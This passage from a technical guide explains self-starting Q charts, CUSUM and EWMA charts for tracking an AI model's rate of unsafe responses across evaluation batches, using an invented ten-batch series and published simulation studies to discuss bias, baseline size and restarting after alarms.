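| 8 | 5 | 18 of 280 | 1.63 | 1.29 |
| 9 | 6 | 23 of 320 | 1.88 | 1.57 |
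| 10 | 5 | 29 of 360 | 1.23 | 0.93 |

No score comes near 3. Batches 7, 8 and 10 each have 5 unsafe responses, but their mid-p scores fall from 1.54 to 1.29 to 0.93 because each is scored against a record that includes the earlier high batches. Quesenberry warned from the start that after a lasting shift, a chart with unknown parameters eventually settles back into the pattern of a stable process.

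He also examined rules that use several scores together. One signals an increase when three consecutive scores exceed 1, another when four of the last five do, and a third when nine in a row are above 0. These rules are more sensitive than the usual limit at 3, but in his simulations of 30 in-control points, the three-in-a-row rule raised a false alarm about 2.3 times as often as that limit.

In the invented series, the three-in-a-row rule signals at batch 9 with either kind of score. The other two rules signal at batch 10 with the plain scores but do not signal with the mid-p scores. The nine-in-a-row signal depends heavily on the upward bias, since it needs batches 2 to 6 to count as high, and four of those five have only 2 unsafe responses. The bias matters even more on charts that accumulate Q scores, because every score adds its bias to the total.

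### Very low unsafe rates

At a rate of 0.1%, 96% of 40-prompt batches contain no unsafe responses, and the plain Q chart can give infinite scores. Until the first unsafe response appears, the total S is zero, so the probability of "zero or fewer" is 1 and the score is infinite. The batch with the first unsafe response also scores infinity, because it contains every unsafe response so far. Mid-p scores remain finite, but nearly every point on the chart is still uninformative. A clean batch after a clean history scores 0, and a batch with one unsafe response out of 40 after 1,000 clean prompts scores 2.07.

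Other methods also perform poorly in this range. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) covers a different chart for yes-or-no data, with thresholds simulated at a rate of 50%. At other rates that chart raises too few alarms rather than too many, though the effect is small until the rate falls below about 1%.

Counting the prompts from one failure to the next works better for rare failures. If each prompt fails independently with probability p, the number of prompts up to and including the next failure follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p. A run of unusually short gaps suggests that the rate has risen.

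Albers, in *Negative Binomial charts for monitoring high-quality processes*, explains the weakness of judging each gap separately. If p = 0.1% and the false-alarm probability is 0.5% per failure, or one false alarm per 200 failures, the chart signals only when the next failure comes within 5 prompts. That rarely happens, even after a moderate rise in the rate. Albers instead waits for several failures before each decision. With three, the third failure should arrive after about 3,000 prompts, and the chart signals if it arrives within 508. He triples the false-alarm probability per decision to 1.5% because there are a third as many decisions, so both charts have the same average run length when in control. If the rate doubled, the single-gap chart would need about 50,000 prompts on average to signal, and the three-failure chart about 18,000.

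Both charts require a known p. Albers warns that estimating it from a baseline gives large relative errors unless the baseline is unrealistically long, because p and the intended false-alarm probability are both tiny.

Geometric Q charts, another of Quesenberry's extensions, avoid the estimate with the same trick as before. Suppose there have been r failures in T prompts, and the last prompt was a failure. If the rate was constant, every arrangement of the other r − 1 failures among the first T − 1 prompts is equally likely. The chance that the latest gap is y prompts or fewer is then

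P(Y ≤ y) = 1 − C(T − y − 1, r − 1)/C(T − 1, r − 1)

and p has dropped out again. A short gap gives a low probability, so the evaluator reverses the sign of the score to make higher mean worse. Gaps can take thousands of values, which makes the correction for whole numbers negligible.

A single gap between failures can also establish very little. If the first three failures took 3,000 prompts and the fourth came only 100 prompts later, the score would be 1.32. Only a failure on the very next prompt would push the score above 3. At this failure rate, an evaluator with 40 prompts a week would wait 75 weeks on average for three failures. Geometric charts make better use of rare failures, but evaluators still need far more prompts.

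They also require the prompts to have an order. A batch sent to the model all at once has no natural order, and an evaluator who chose one after seeing the results could make the gaps longer or shorter at will. It is safest to shuffle the prompts and fix their order before the run.

### When the premises fail

The binomial and geometric scores both assume that responses are independent, that every prompt has the same failure rate, and that the early data come from a state worth treating as normal.

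Responses in a safety evaluation can easily fail to be independent. Suppose a batch contains 8 harmful requests, each worded in 5 ways, and the model either refuses all five wordings of a request or complies with all five. If it complies with each request 5% of the time, the average is still 2 unsafe responses out of 40, but they come in groups of five. A batch has 5 or more unsafe responses about 34% of the time, compared with 4.8% if the responses were independent, and 10 or more about 5.7% of the time. After 12 unsafe responses in 240, a batch with 10 would get a mid-p score of 3.7, so the evaluator could expect a false alarm roughly every 17 batches. Adding more earlier batches would not correct this, because the hypergeometric formula uses only their total number of failures, not how unevenly those failures were spread. The normal Q chart does adjust for uneven results, but it needs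 many more than six batches to do so reliably.

The invented series violates the assumption of a common rate because its prompt mix changes after batch 6. If batch 7 had consisted of 40 adversarial prompts, the unchanged model would have produced 8 unsafe responses on average, enough to trigger an alarm on the plain Q chart. The urn argument fails here because unsafe responses are more likely on adversarial prompts. The fix is to compare each batch with the rate expected for its own prompts.

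A bad start is harder to notice because it produces no unusual scores. If a faulty system prompt had been in place from the first day and batches 1 to 6 had each contained 5 unsafe responses, their scores would all be close to zero. If the developer then fixed the fault and batch 7 had only 2 unsafe responses, its mid-p score would be −1.38, which is also unremarkable. A Q chart can show that a model has changed since monitoring began, but not that it was acceptable at the time. If an evaluator has a trustworthy rate from elsewhere, such as a long record on the same model and prompts, it is better to use that rate. Quesenberry's formulas allow for known parameters, and he assumes that anyone who has them will use them.

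The same contamination can happen later if nobody acts on an alarm. Bourazas and colleagues illustrate this with their own predictive chart, which also updates after every result. They put a single large outlier at point 15 of a series of 30 and left it in the record. The limits widened at once and were still too wide at point 30. They advise stopping at the alarm, looking for a cause, and restarting from the data collected before the alarm.

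## Self-starting CUSUM and EWMA charts

No batch in the invented series has a mid-p score above 1.6, so the Q chart raises no alarm. But the last four scores are 1.54, 1.29, 1.57 and 0.93, which average 1.33. If the model were in control, a single score would reach 1.57 about 6% of the time, and the average of four would reach 1.33 only about 0.4% of the time, because averaging four independent scores halves the standard deviation.

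The 0.4% overstates the evidence because it is calculated as if the evaluator had picked batches 7 to 10 in advance. Each new batch gives the evaluator another run of recent batches to examine, and some runs will look unusual by chance. CUSUM and EWMA charts combine the scores by a fixed rule, with a limit that accounts for checking after every batch.

Self-starting CUSUM and EWMA charts detect lasting shifts much more often than a limit on single points. Quesenberry simulated 40 in-control normal values followed by 30 more with a mean one standard deviation higher, and repeated this 5,000 times. The usual limit at 3 on the Q chart detected the shift within those 30 points in 18.3% of runs. A CUSUM of the same scores detected it in 71.5%, and an EWMA in 75.0%. In a later study of binomial counts, Quesenberry again found that the CUSUM and EWMA were the most sensitive to lasting shifts, and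 about equally so.

### The self-starting CUSUM

Hawkins introduced the self-starting CUSUM in 1987, four years before the first Q charts. The form now in wide use comes from a 1998 book by Hawkins and Olwell. As Bourazas (2024), in *A comparative study of self-starting CUSUM control charts for location shifts*, sets it out for normal measurements, each new value x goes through these steps:

1. Subtract the mean m of the earlier values from x and divide by their standard deviation s.
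2. Convert the result into a normal score Q through Student's t distribution, exactly as on a Q chart.
3. Add the score to the running sum, Cᵣ = max(0, Cᵣ₋₁ + Qᵣ − k), and raise an alarm if the sum exceeds h.
4. If there is no alarm, update m and s to include x.

The sum stays at zero for the first two values, which have no score. The chart needs to store only the count r, the mean and the standard deviation, because

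mᵣ = mᵣ₋₁ + (xᵣ − mᵣ₋₁)/r

sᵣ² = sᵣ₋₁² × (r − 2)/(r − 1) + (xᵣ − mᵣ₋₁)²/r

The update has to come last. Otherwise each value would be part of the standard used to judge it, and a large value would look less unusual than it is.

In Quesenberry's example data, the third value, 15.008, scored 1.73, which raises the sum to 1.23 with k = 0.5. The update then moves the mean from 14.982 to 14.991 and the standard deviation from 0.0028 to 0.0151, so a fourth value of 15.008 would score only 0.80. A self-starting chart absorbs a shift in this way because the new level becomes part of its estimate of normal, which shrinks the scores.

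For normal data, the in-control scores are independent and standard normal, so an evaluator can take h from the ordinary CUSUM tables for known parameters. The detection times in those tables don't apply, because they are calculated for scores that stay high after a shift. On a self-starting chart, the scores fall as the estimates adjust to the new data.

For counts of unsafe responses in each batch, the hypergeometric probability from the binomial Q chart replaces the first two steps, and the update step adds the latest batch to the totals. The other steps are the same.

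### The EWMA of Q scores

The EWMA version takes a weighted average of the scores:

Zₜ = λQₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁, starting from Z₀ = 0

The EWMA chart's limits are at ±L√(λ/(2 − λ)). The centre is always zero and the standard deviation of a score is always one, so the limits don't depend on the process being monitored.

Quesenberry designed an EWMA and a two-sided CUSUM to match each other. The EWMA has a weight of λ = 0.25 and limits at ±1.096 (L = 2.90), and the CUSUM has k = 0.75 and h = 3.34. With known parameters, the in-control average run length (ARL) is 372.6 for the EWMA and 370.5 for the CUSUM, and both take an average of 5.18 points to detect a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. He saw little difference between them but preferred the EWMA.

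### Choosing k, h and the weight

The rule that k should be half the shift sought comes from comparing how likely a score z is with and without the shift. Suppose the mean score is 0 in control and δ after the shift. The logarithm of the ratio of the shifted normal density to the in-control one is δ(z − δ/2), which is positive when z is above δ/2. Subtracting k = δ/2 from each score therefore makes the sum go up when the score is more likely under the shift and down when it is less likely.

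Here δ is measured in standard deviations of a batch's unsafe count, so it depends on the batch size as well as the rate. With 40 prompts and an in-control rate of 5.6%, the unsafe count has a standard deviation of 1.45. Doubling the rate would add 2.24 unsafe responses per batch, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, so k should be about 0.75, as in Quesenberry's design. With 160 prompts, the same doubling would be a shift of 3.1 standard deviations. If batch sizes differ a lot, a single k therefore corresponds to different changes in rate for different batches.

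The limit h sets how often false alarms occur. SAS gives these average run lengths for an upper CUSUM with k = 0.5 and known parameters:

| h | In control | After a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 117.6 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 335.4 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 930.9 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 2,553.1 | 12.4 |

Each extra unit of h nearly triples the time between false alarms but delays detection by only two batches. After the shift, the sum rises by an average of 0.5 per batch, so it takes two more batches to rise one more unit. When the process is in control, the sum tends to fall, so each extra unit requires a rarer run of high scores. Also watching for decreases halves the in-control ARL, to 58.8 when h = 3. An evaluator who would act only on a rise in unsafe responses should therefore run the upper sum alone.

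The choice of k also determines which shifts the chart detects quickly. The charts in the next table are all two-sided and have an in-control ARL of about 370. The figures come from SAS and a textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, and again assume known parameters.

| Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | EWMA, λ = 0.4 | CUSUM, k = 1, h = 2.5 | CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8 |
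|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 155 | 58 | 68 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.5 |

A small k is best for small shifts and a large k for big ones. The EWMA weight λ works the same way.

A small k also helps on a self-starting chart because a large k subtracts more from each score, and if the sum grows slowly, the estimates have time to absorb the shift. Bourazas found that for a shift of half a standard deviation after 50 in-control values, the average delay was 91 points with k = 0.25 and 183 with k = 0.5. For larger shifts, higher values of k tended to do better. *Design of a Self-Starting Combined Shewhart-CUSUM Chart for Short Run Scenarios* (2024) departs from earlier research on Q scores and argues for a k close to the usual optimum. An evaluator who mainly fears a doubling of the unsafe rate can reasonably follow that advice, but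 a lower k is better for catching slow deterioration.

### The invented series

The table below gives the upper CUSUM, with k = 0.5 and h = 3, and Quesenberry's EWMA for the invented series. The calculations use unrounded scores.

| Batch | CUSUM, plain Q | CUSUM, mid-p | EWMA, plain Q | EWMA, mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 1.39 | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 2.52 | 1.83 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
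| 9 | 3.91 | 2.90 | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 4.64 | 3.33 | 1.19 | 0.87 |

With plain scores, the CUSUM signals at batch 9. With mid-p scores, it falls just short of its limit at batch 9 and signals at batch 10. The p chart never signals. The EWMA signals at batch 9 with plain scores but never with mid-p scores. The EWMA is stricter because its limit of 1.096 gives far fewer false alarms than the CUSUM's limit of h = 3.

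At one batch a week, the CUSUM's nominal in-control ARL of 117.6 means an average of one false alarm every two years and three months. That should be roughly right for mid-p scores, whose in-control mean is near zero and whose standard deviation is slightly below one. It is far too high for plain scores, which are biased upward by about 0.35 at this rate and batch size. With that bias, the sum falls by only about 0.15 per batch on average instead of 0.5, and the in-control ARL would be about 30 batches. The EWMA column shows the same bias, where the plain average is already 0.32 after six batches in which nothing happened.

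*Self-starting monitoring scheme for Poisson count data with varying population sizes* (Shen, Tsui and colleagues, 2015) measured the effect of this bias on an EWMA of Q scores for Poisson counts, with λ = 0.1 and the limit set for an in-control ARL of 200. The actual ARL was 26 at an expected count of 2, which is close to the 2.24 of the invented series. It was 88 at an expected count of 20 and came within a few percent of 200 only when the expected count was in the thousands. Small weights made the problem worse because they let the bias build up for longer. Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to the "less than or equal to" in the cumulative probability and suggest a continuity correction. The mid-p value is one such correction.

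The mid-p CUSUM is therefore the chart to trust here, but whether it signals depends on h. With h = 4.095, the limit for an in-control ARL of 370, it would not have signalled within the ten batches, and with h = 5 it might never have signalled. If every later batch also had 5 unsafe responses, the mid-p scores would keep shrinking as the high batches entered the record. The sum would peak at about 4.5 at batch 18 and then decline, even though the rate had stayed high.

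An alarm also gives a rough estimate of when the change began and how large it was. The mid-p sum was last at zero at batch 6, which suggests that the change came between batches 6 and 7. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* estimates the new mean as k + C/N, where N is the number of batches since the sum was last zero. Here that is 0.5 + 3.33/4, or 1.33 standard deviations above the old level, which corresponds to an unsafe rate of about 10%. The counts themselves give 21 out of 160, or 13.1%. The estimate is too low mainly because the later scores were measured against a baseline that already included part of the rise, so on a self-starting chart it is better to estimate the new rate from the counts.

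An evaluator with only these totals could conclude that the overall unsafe rate had probably risen after batch 6, but could not tell from the alarm whether the model, the prompts, or the grader had changed.

### Limits that change with batch size

Hawkins and Olwell removed the bias from Poisson counts another way. They find the cumulative probability of the new count given the earlier ones, then find the count with the nearest cumulative probability in a Poisson distribution with a fixed mean. They chart that count instead of a normal score. Both probabilities include the whole probability of the observed count, which is probably why the bias largely cancels. In simulations by Shen and colleagues, an EWMA of these converted counts had an in-control ARL within about 10% of its target, even at an expected count of 2. But the method works only when every sample is the same size.

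Shen and colleagues wanted a chart for disease rates, where the population changes from year to year. They chart standardized counts and leave the difficulty to the limit. If θ̂ is the total of all earlier cases divided by the total of all earlier populations, then for a new count x in a population of n,

S = (x − nθ̂)/√(nθ̂)

Zₜ = max(0, (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁ + λSₜ), starting from Z₀ = 0

The distribution of this average depends on the population size and the unknown rate, so no fixed limit suits it. Instead, a computer calculates a separate limit for each point to keep the probability of a false alarm at each step equal to a constant α, given no earlier false alarm. With α = 0.005, the in-control ARL should be about 200.

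To find the limit at each step, the computer keeps a large set of imaginary charts of an in-control process:

1. Estimate θ̂ from all the earlier data.
2. For each of, say, 20,000 imaginary charts, draw a random Poisson count with mean nθ̂, using the actual size of the new sample, and update that chart's weighted average.
3. Set the limit at the value that a share α of the imaginary averages exceed.
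4. Compare the real average with this limit. If there is no alarm, discard the imaginary charts above the limit, refill the set with random copies of the others, and go on to the next sample.

The last step discards the imaginary charts that crossed their limit because a real chart that is still running has never crossed its own, and the imaginary charts should have the same history.

In simulations, the method kept the in-control ARL near its target. With only 10 earlier counts and a target of 200, the average in-control ARL was between 184 and 192, depending on the weight. An EWMA with λ = 0.1 that estimated the rate once from the same 10 counts had an average ARL of 577. When sample sizes rose, fell or varied at random, the method's ARL stayed between 183 and 196.

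Shen and colleagues also checked how much the in-control ARL depended on the early data, the issue that Keefe and colleagues raised. Across 100 sets of early data, the ARLs had a standard deviation of about 14 to 21 for a target of 200. Part of that spread is simulation noise. They estimated each ARL from 400 runs, and an average of 400 run lengths would have a standard deviation of about 10 even if the early data had no effect.

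The worked example uses melanoma diagnoses among women in Manhattan. The chart used the 19 years from 1976 to 1994 as its history, with λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. In 1995 the average was 0.087 and the limit was 0.244. In 1996 the average rose to 0.327, above a limit of 0.310, and the chart raised an alarm. An EWMA of Q scores and an EWMA with a rate fixed from the first 19 years both signalled a year later, though one series can't show that the new chart is generally faster. The example also shows how the limits change over time. They start low because the average starts at zero and has had little time to move away from it.

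The same procedure would suit evaluation batches if the computer drew binomial counts out of n instead of Poisson counts. Shen and colleagues note that the procedure also works with CUSUM charts. Suppose an evaluator started such an EWMA at batch 7 of the invented series, with a history of 13 unsafe responses out of 240 and α = 0.01. A batch of 40 prompts would raise an alarm at 7 unsafe responses, or 17.5%. A batch of 80 would raise one at 11, or 13.8%.

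Simulated limits can't always match the chosen false-alarm rate exactly, because counts are whole numbers. The chance of 7 or more unsafe responses out of 40 is 0.5% at the estimated rate, and the chance of 6 or more is 2.0%, so no limit gives exactly 1%. This matters most for the first few points, before the average has combined enough counts to take many different values.

Using too few simulated charts also lowers the in-control ARL. With 200 charts and α = 0.005, the limit depends on the single highest value, and the ARL fell from 200 to about 125 or lower. Shen and colleagues found 5,000 charts enough for small λ and suggest up to 20,000 when λ is close to 1. They also advise against starting with almost no history, and say that satisfactory detection may need at least 20 to 40 in-control observations before the shift, which is more batches than most evaluators will have.

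### Adding a limit for single batches

CUSUM charts are slower than Shewhart charts to react to a very large shift, and a high h can make them miss a single bad batch. If a grader malfunctioned and marked 12 of 40 responses unsafe in batch 7, the mid-p score would be 4.2. That would raise a CUSUM with k = 0.5 from zero to 3.7, which is enough for an alarm if h = 3 but not if h = 5. With h = 5, the sum would fall back to zero without an alarm if the next batches were normal.

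The usual remedy is to run a Shewhart chart alongside the CUSUM and act on an alarm from either. This takes almost no extra work on a self-starting chart because the Q scores are already there. *Design of a Self-Starting Combined Shewhart-CUSUM Chart for Short Run Scenarios* (2024) uses the Shewhart part to detect large, temporary shifts and the CUSUM part to detect small to medium, lasting ones. Two rules give more false alarms than one, so the evaluator should widen at least one of the limits. The Shewhart rule helps most when h is large, because with a small h a single high score can trigger the CUSUM by itself. With k = 0.5 and h = 3, any score above 3.5 does this.

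### Restarting after an alarm

Restarting a CUSUM from the earlier in-control data, as Bourazas advises, requires care because those data end well before the alarm. The chart usually needs several shifted batches to raise an alarm. In the invented series, dropping only batch 10 would leave batches 7 to 9 in the record, with an unsafe rate of 8.1%. Ending the record at batch 6, where the sum was last zero, gives 5.4%.

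Which batches to keep in the record depends on what the investigation finds. If the developer has deliberately replaced the model and accepts its new rate, the old batches no longer describe normal behaviour and the chart needs a new history. If nobody finds a cause, keeping all ten batches would make 8.5% the new normal rate by default. It seems safer to leave the high batches out until someone has explained them, even if the chart then raises another alarm. However, reusing the old record carries over any error in it, and Lombard and Hawkins's defence of the nominal ARL then no longer applies.

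The sum also has to restart after a repair. Because the repair may have failed, Lucas and Crosier proposed a head start, which sets the sum to h/2 instead of zero. For a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that this cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 points to 6.35. The in-control ARL falls only from 465 to 430, because the sum soon returns to zero if the repair worked.

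In the invented series, a head start with h = 3 would start the sum at 1.5. If the evaluator restored the record of the first six batches and the next two batches again had 5 unsafe responses each, the mid-p sum would rise to 2.54 and then 3.33. The chart would then raise an alarm at the second batch after the restart, compared with the fourth when the sum started from zero.

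## How much history is needed to detect a shift

An evaluator can conclude from a lack of alarms that the model has not changed only if the early batches were sound, any change would have been large enough to detect, and enough in-control data came before it. Self-starting charts are especially likely to miss a change that follows too little in-control data.

### How a chart absorbs a shift

An *absorbed shift* is one that a self-starting chart fails to flag before the shifted data enter its estimate of normal. Suppose a mean rises by δ standard deviations after c in-control values. After j shifted values, the running mean has risen by δj/(c + j) on average, so the next value is on average only δc/(c + j) above it. When j = c, this gap is half the original shift.

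The running standard deviation also grows, because the record now mixes two levels. With c values before a shift of δ standard deviations and j values after it, the estimated variance rises on average by δ²cj/((c + j)(c + j − 1)) times the true variance. With ten values on each side of a shift of three standard deviations, the estimated standard deviation is about 1.8 times the true one. A new value at the shifted level is three true standard deviations from the old mean, but only about 0.8 estimated standard deviations from the running mean.

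With very little history, a Q chart can miss a huge shift. Suppose five earlier values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every later value is exactly 6. The first later value gets a Q score of 2.78, just under the limit of 3, because five values give only a rough estimate of the true spread. Adding it to the record raises the standard deviation from 1 to 2.6, so the next four scores are 1.49, 1.19, 1.03 and 0.92. Quesenberry's EWMA, which has a limit of 1.096, peaks at 0.98 and never signals. In simulations of a shift this large after five earlier values, Quesenberry found that the EWMA signalled within 30 points in only 37.5% of runs.

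Once the chart has settled at the new level, further quiet points are no evidence that the old change didn't happen.

### Detection after short histories

The simulation with 40 earlier values, described with the self-starting CUSUM, was one setting in a larger study. Quesenberry varied the number of earlier values from 5 to 100 and the shift from half a standard deviation to six. Each setting had 5,000 runs, with 30 values after the shift. These are the shares of runs that signalled within those 30 values after a shift of one standard deviation, when the charts had to estimate both the mean and the standard deviation:

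| Earlier values | Single score beyond 3 | Four of last five beyond 1 | CUSUM | EWMA | Chance of a shift after 30 quiet EWMA points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1% | 16.5% | 12.9% | 14.3% | 47% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 26.5% | 27.3% | 30.8% | 42% |
| 20 | 11.9% | 42.4% | 49.3% | 53.8% | 32% |
| 40 | 18.3% | 59.4% | 71.5% | 75.0% | 21% |
| 70 | 25.9% | 70.9% | 83.7% | 87.5% | 11% |
| 100 | 29.5% | 77.3% | 89.1% | 91.0% | 9% |
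| Parameters known | 50% | 89.5% | 97.5% | 98.3% | 2% |

The last column applies Bayes' rule to the EWMA results, assuming the evaluator initially gave a 50% chance to a shift of this size at this point. With five earlier values, 30 points without an alarm lower that probability only to 47%, because the EWMA is nearly as likely to raise no alarm with a shift as without one. When there is no shift, it raises an alarm in about 4% of runs.

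Simple run rules can detect a shift more often than the EWMA or CUSUM when the history is very short. With five earlier values and a shift of two standard deviations, the EWMA signalled in 24% of runs, the CUSUM in 28%, the four-of-five rule in 32%, and the rule of nine in a row on the same side of zero in 47%. The nine-in-a-row rule has an advantage because it uses only the sign of each score, which stays the same when an inflated standard deviation shrinks the score.

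Quesenberry preferred that rule for histories of up to about 15 values. The case for it is weaker with a history of 10 values, where the CUSUM matched it for a shift of two standard deviations (75% against 74%). An evaluator with weekly batches would also need at least nine weeks after a change to collect nine shifted scores.

Knowing the in-control mean helps much more than knowing the standard deviation. With five earlier values and a shift of one standard deviation, the EWMA signalled in 73% of runs when given the true mean and in 31% when given the true standard deviation. A reliable estimate of the unsafe rate from an earlier, comparable evaluation could therefore be more useful than months of new batches.

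### Why small shifts take so long

Bourazas measured detection delays instead of detection rates. With a self-starting CUSUM (k = 0.25), the mean delay in detecting a shift of half a standard deviation was about 289 points when the shift came after 10 in-control values and 46 when it came after 100.

Absorption explains most of the difference. The CUSUM tends to rise only while the average score exceeds k, which is 0.25 here. The average score starts near 0.5 and falls to 0.25 once there are as many shifted values as in-control ones. If the standard deviation is known, the expected total rise over that period is about 1 after 10 in-control values and about 10 after 100. A two-sided chart with this k needs a limit of about 8 for an in-control ARL of 370. With 100 earlier values, the shift itself can push the sum over that limit. With 10, an alarm depends mostly on chance variation, and a chart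 that gives no alarm during that period may run for hundreds of points before chance variation triggers one.

A better chart could not fully solve this problem. Suppose someone knew exactly when the shift happened and compared the c values before it with the j values after it. The expected standardized difference would be

δ√(cj/(c + j))

which stays below δ√c however many later values arrive. For half a standard deviation and 10 earlier values, that ceiling is 1.6. Even unlimited later data would leave too much doubt about the old mean. With 100 earlier values the ceiling is 5.

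More history also speeds detection in pass-or-fail data. In simulations from *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, detecting a rise from 10% to 20% took an average of 163 observations when 50 observations preceded the rise and 56 when 300 did. A CUSUM given both rates averaged 44.

### From standard deviations to unsafe responses

With a standard deviation of 1.45 unsafe responses per 40-prompt batch, or 3.6 percentage points, the half-standard-deviation shift in Bourazas's comparison would raise the unsafe-response rate from 5.6% to 7.4%. At one batch a week, a delay of 289 points would last five and a half years, and a delay of 46 points would last nearly eleven months.

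The ceiling also gives a rough minimum for planning. The next table shows how many earlier batches it takes for the expected standardized difference to reach 3:

| Rise from 5.6% to | Size in standard deviations | Earlier batches, with unlimited later data | Earlier batches, with as many after as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 0.5 | 36 | 72 |
| 9.2% | 1.0 | 9 | 18 |
| 11.2% | 1.5 | 4 | 8 |

These figures are optimistic, because an expected value of 3 gives only about an even chance of reaching 3, and in practice the time of the shift is unknown. Still, they suggest that six batches are a reasonable start for detecting a doubling but far too few for detecting a rise of a third.

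The detection rates and delays from Quesenberry's 1993 study and Bourazas's comparison are for normal data, so they don't apply directly to counts. They are too pessimistic for very large shifts. A binomial Q chart calculates the expected spread from the unsafe rate, so uncertainty about the standard deviation can't mask a single extreme batch. If the first five batches of the invented series were followed by one with 11 unsafe responses, a rise of about six standard deviations, its mid-p score would be 3.8 and the chart would signal at once.

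For smaller shifts, the closest comparison from normally distributed data is probably the case where the standard deviation is known and the mean is not. In that case, Quesenberry's EWMA detected a shift of one standard deviation in 31% of runs after 5 earlier values, 50% after 10, 72% after 20 and 94% after 100. These percentages are only a guide, because small counts are discrete and skewed, and their spread grows with the rate. Quesenberry's 1995 study of binomial counts supports the ranking of the methods, since the four-of-five rule was a good general test there and a single score beyond 3 was generally a poor one.

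### When the early data are unsound

A single bad batch at the start can mislead a self-starting chart long afterward, even if the fault doesn't last through all the early batches as the faulty system prompt did in the Q chart example.

Suppose a misconfigured grader had marked 8 responses unsafe in batch 1 of the invented series instead of 2, and every other count stayed the same. The record before batch 7 would then be 19 unsafe responses out of 240, or 7.9%, instead of 5.4%. The 5 unsafe responses in batch 7 would have a mid-p score of 0.93 instead of 1.54. By batch 10 the CUSUM would be only 1.44 instead of 3.33, so it would not trigger the alarm at h = 3.

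The main visible symptom would be a score of −1.95 for batch 2, which looks like an improvement, so an evaluator who runs only an upper CUSUM could easily ignore it. Unusually low scores in the first few batches are therefore worth checking, even if only increases matter later. The evaluator should also read some of the early responses and grades by hand.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to collect more prompts at the start. For a given change in the unsafe rate, the ceiling depends on the total number of earlier prompts, so one opening batch of 400 gives about the same ceiling as ten batches of 40. A large opening batch costs more money before monitoring begins, and any problem with the model, prompts or grader that day could affect all 400 results. Splitting the opening prompts over several days would reduce that risk.

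An evaluator can freeze the record after a set number of batches so that later shifts cannot enter the estimate. If the record in the invented series were frozen at batch 6, the mid-p CUSUM with h = 3 would signal at batch 9 instead of batch 10. If later batches continued to have 5 unsafe responses each, the sum would pass 5 at batch 11, whereas with continuous updating it would peak at about 4.5.

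But freezing brings back the problem of a short baseline. When the expected count is estimated from six batches of 40, its standard error is 0.41 batch standard deviations, nearly as large as the allowance k = 0.5. At a true rate of 5.6%, there is a 13% chance that the estimate is too low by at least half a batch standard deviation, which cancels the allowance.

A compromise is to hold new data back until they look safe to add. Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, tested a rule of this kind by Capizzi and Masarotto. The chart standardizes the d values it is holding back and sums their squares. It adds the values to the record only if the sum is below 1.5d − 50. When the process is in control, the squares average about 1, so an update takes about 100 values. A shift of δ standard deviations raises the average to about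 1 + δ². A shift of 0.5 therefore delays the update to about 200 values, and a shift above 0.7 tends to block it altogether.

With 50 baseline values and a target ARL of 370, more than 60% of Shewhart charts still added shifted data to the record before they signalled a shift of half a standard deviation. Surprisingly, Huberts and colleagues found that contaminated updates could even improve detection, because the benefit of a larger sample could outweigh the bias. A chart with 50 baseline values needed limits at 3.61 estimated standard deviations to guarantee its in-control performance, but one with 165 values needed only 3.26. Even if 115 of those 165 values came from a mean a quarter of a standard deviation higher, the upper limit would be about 3.45 true standard deviations above the old mean, which is tighter than the limit with 50 values. With 500 or more baseline values, this benefit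 had mostly gone, and they recommended not updating the estimates when looking for shifts of up to one standard deviation.

In an example from a truck factory, bolt-tightening measurements shifted shortly after the 200th. A chart using the original update rule never updated and signalled at measurement 255, while one with faster updates signalled at measurement 220.

The original rule can't update until it has 34 new values, which takes eight months with weekly batches. Evaluators could use a simpler version that leaves the three most recent batches out of the record each time. In the invented series, the mid-p CUSUM would then reach 3.11 at batch 9, again one batch earlier than with continuous updating. The record would be smaller, however. Batch 7 would be compared with 120 earlier prompts instead of 240, and its score would fall from 1.54 to 1.29. Successive scores would also no longer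 be independent, so the usual limits would be approximate.

The evaluator can cap the count that any one batch adds to the record. If a grader fault produced 12 unsafe responses in batch 7, the recorded rate would rise from 5.4% to 8.9% without a cap, but only to 6.8% with a cap of 6. That cap would not change the actual counts of 5 and 6 in the invented series, so it protects against isolated bad batches but not against a moderate, lasting shift. It also biases the estimated rate slightly downward. Quesenberry considered removing outliers altogether and concluded that this often improves sensitivity a lot while only slightly disturbing the in-control behaviour.

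*Cleaning the record after an alarm.* A 2019 study by Huberts and colleagues shows the value of tracing a shift back to its start. Its simulated charts began with five samples of five measurements and were updated over the next 1,995 samples. The process sometimes shifted by three standard deviations and stayed shifted until an alarm. When users removed only the samples that raised alarms, the in-control average run length (ARL) after all the updates averaged 371 for Shewhart charts, 178 for CUSUMs and 23 for EWMAs. The Shewhart charts caught nearly every bad sample immediately, while the other two let many into the record before they signalled. With rarer shifts of half a standard deviation, all three did badly, with ARLs of 143 to 189. When users could trace each shift to its start and remove all the affected samples, the ARLs were between 342 and 370 for both sizes of shift.

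Bourazas describes the period just after a shift as a window of opportunity and advises reacting quickly to the first signal. Waiting for the next few batches to confirm a suspected shift can let the shifted data become part of the chart's baseline.

An evaluator can get confirmation sooner by running extra prompts at once, with the same mix and grader, and comparing them with the record from before the suspicious batch. After batch 7 of the invented series, for example, 10 unsafe responses in 80 extra prompts would have a mid-p score of about 2.0 against the first six batches, without counting batch 7 itself. At a steady unsafe rate of 5.6%, about 7% of batches have 5 or more unsafe responses, so an evaluator who followed up every such batch would run extra prompts three or four times a year when the model had not changed. That seems acceptable when the alternative is to miss a lasting rise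 in harmful compliance.

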